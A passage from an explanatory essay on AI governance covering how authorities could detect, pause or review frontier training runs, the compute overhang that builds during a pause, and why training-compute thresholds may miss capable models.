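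Cloud companies can see more, because they record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but no one has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Belfield suggests that an auditor could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be running a job the developer hasn't reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use without seeing what it is computing.

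OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that a developer can stop a run quickly when it wants to. An outside authority usually lacks the legal power to order this, even where it has the physical means. Under a 2025 Texas law, transmission companies must cut power to large, non-critical customers connected after that year if the grid has to shed load. Cutting power could also stop a training run, but the law provides for it only to protect the grid. A developer with generators could keep training during an outage, and one without them could resume from its last checkpoint when the power returned.

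In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in evaluators. Embedded evaluators would give outsiders much better access to training runs, but someone with authority would still need to act on their warnings.

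*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an "Off Switch" before they need it. This would give them the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI everywhere on demand. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of current AI development. The paper also favors using the Off Switch for a moratorium that might last decades. A reader who rejects the moratorium could still accept the Off Switch, since building it wouldn't commit governments to using it. But the same infrastructure would give governments a lot of control over private computing, and a halt would delay the benefits of AI. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan would be difficult to carry out and isn't a complete strategy.

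### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A ban on large training runs doesn't by itself stop construction, so developers would have more chips when it ended than when it began. Critics of pauses call this a compute overhang. If governments banned large runs for a year from December 1, 2026, the ban would end just after November 2027. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections, the largest site by that month is QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about 2.4 times as many as Colossus 2 has now.

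A run that would have taken four months on Colossus 2 would take about 51 days at Cedar Rapids. It would finish in late January 2028 instead of early April 2027, so a 12-month ban would delay it by less than ten months. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the developer could get the same result in 17 days. The developer could instead train for the full four months with about seven times the effective computation of the original run, and no one would have seen models of intermediate size first.

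This is a good argument against a ban that covers only training runs, but it depends on developers continuing to buy chips. Some would cut their orders if they couldn't train larger models, but others couldn't cut much, because they have long contracts that are hard to cancel, as Anthropic does, or need the chips to serve customers. The pause could also be worth the later jump if researchers used the time to make the next models safer.

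Adding a ban on new sites wouldn't prevent the accumulation during a one-year pause, because the ban would take 16 months to have any effect. Adding a ban on chip deliveries would prevent it. But developers would then have to pay for empty buildings, and chip makers would lose their largest customers, so this ban would probably meet much more resistance than a limit on runs. It would also have to cover other countries to stop buyers from moving their orders abroad.

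### Before and after release

Outside authorities have little time to intervene between the end of pretraining and a model's public release. xAI released Grok 3 about six weeks after Musk said its pretraining was complete. Belfield proposes that regulators use this time to review independent tests and, if the results are poor, require more safeguards before authorizing release. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, but only when developers agree.

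Refusing a release immediately keeps the model from customers, but it doesn't protect anyone from what the model does during development, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A thief could also copy the model while regulators are still reviewing it.

Rules based on training compute may not identify the right models to review. A model can become more capable after training if it reasons for longer, produces many answers and picks the best, or uses software tools. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training takes only 10²⁴, a tenth of the European threshold, when the model does more work on each question. Better training methods cause the same problem. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, needed training compute of little more than half the threshold.

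Ansari still considers the thresholds useful for an initial selection. Extra computation on each question also needs chips, so a company that serves millions of users this way needs a large cluster and keeps records of its users. Ansari examines 20 ways to oversee models in use, 15 of which already have some commercial technology behind them. None is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself.

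An authority can still intervene after a model's release if the model stays on its developer's servers. It can order the company to restrict a dangerous feature or certain customers, and the change can take effect the same day. If the developer publishes the model's weights instead, anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model won't remove those copies.
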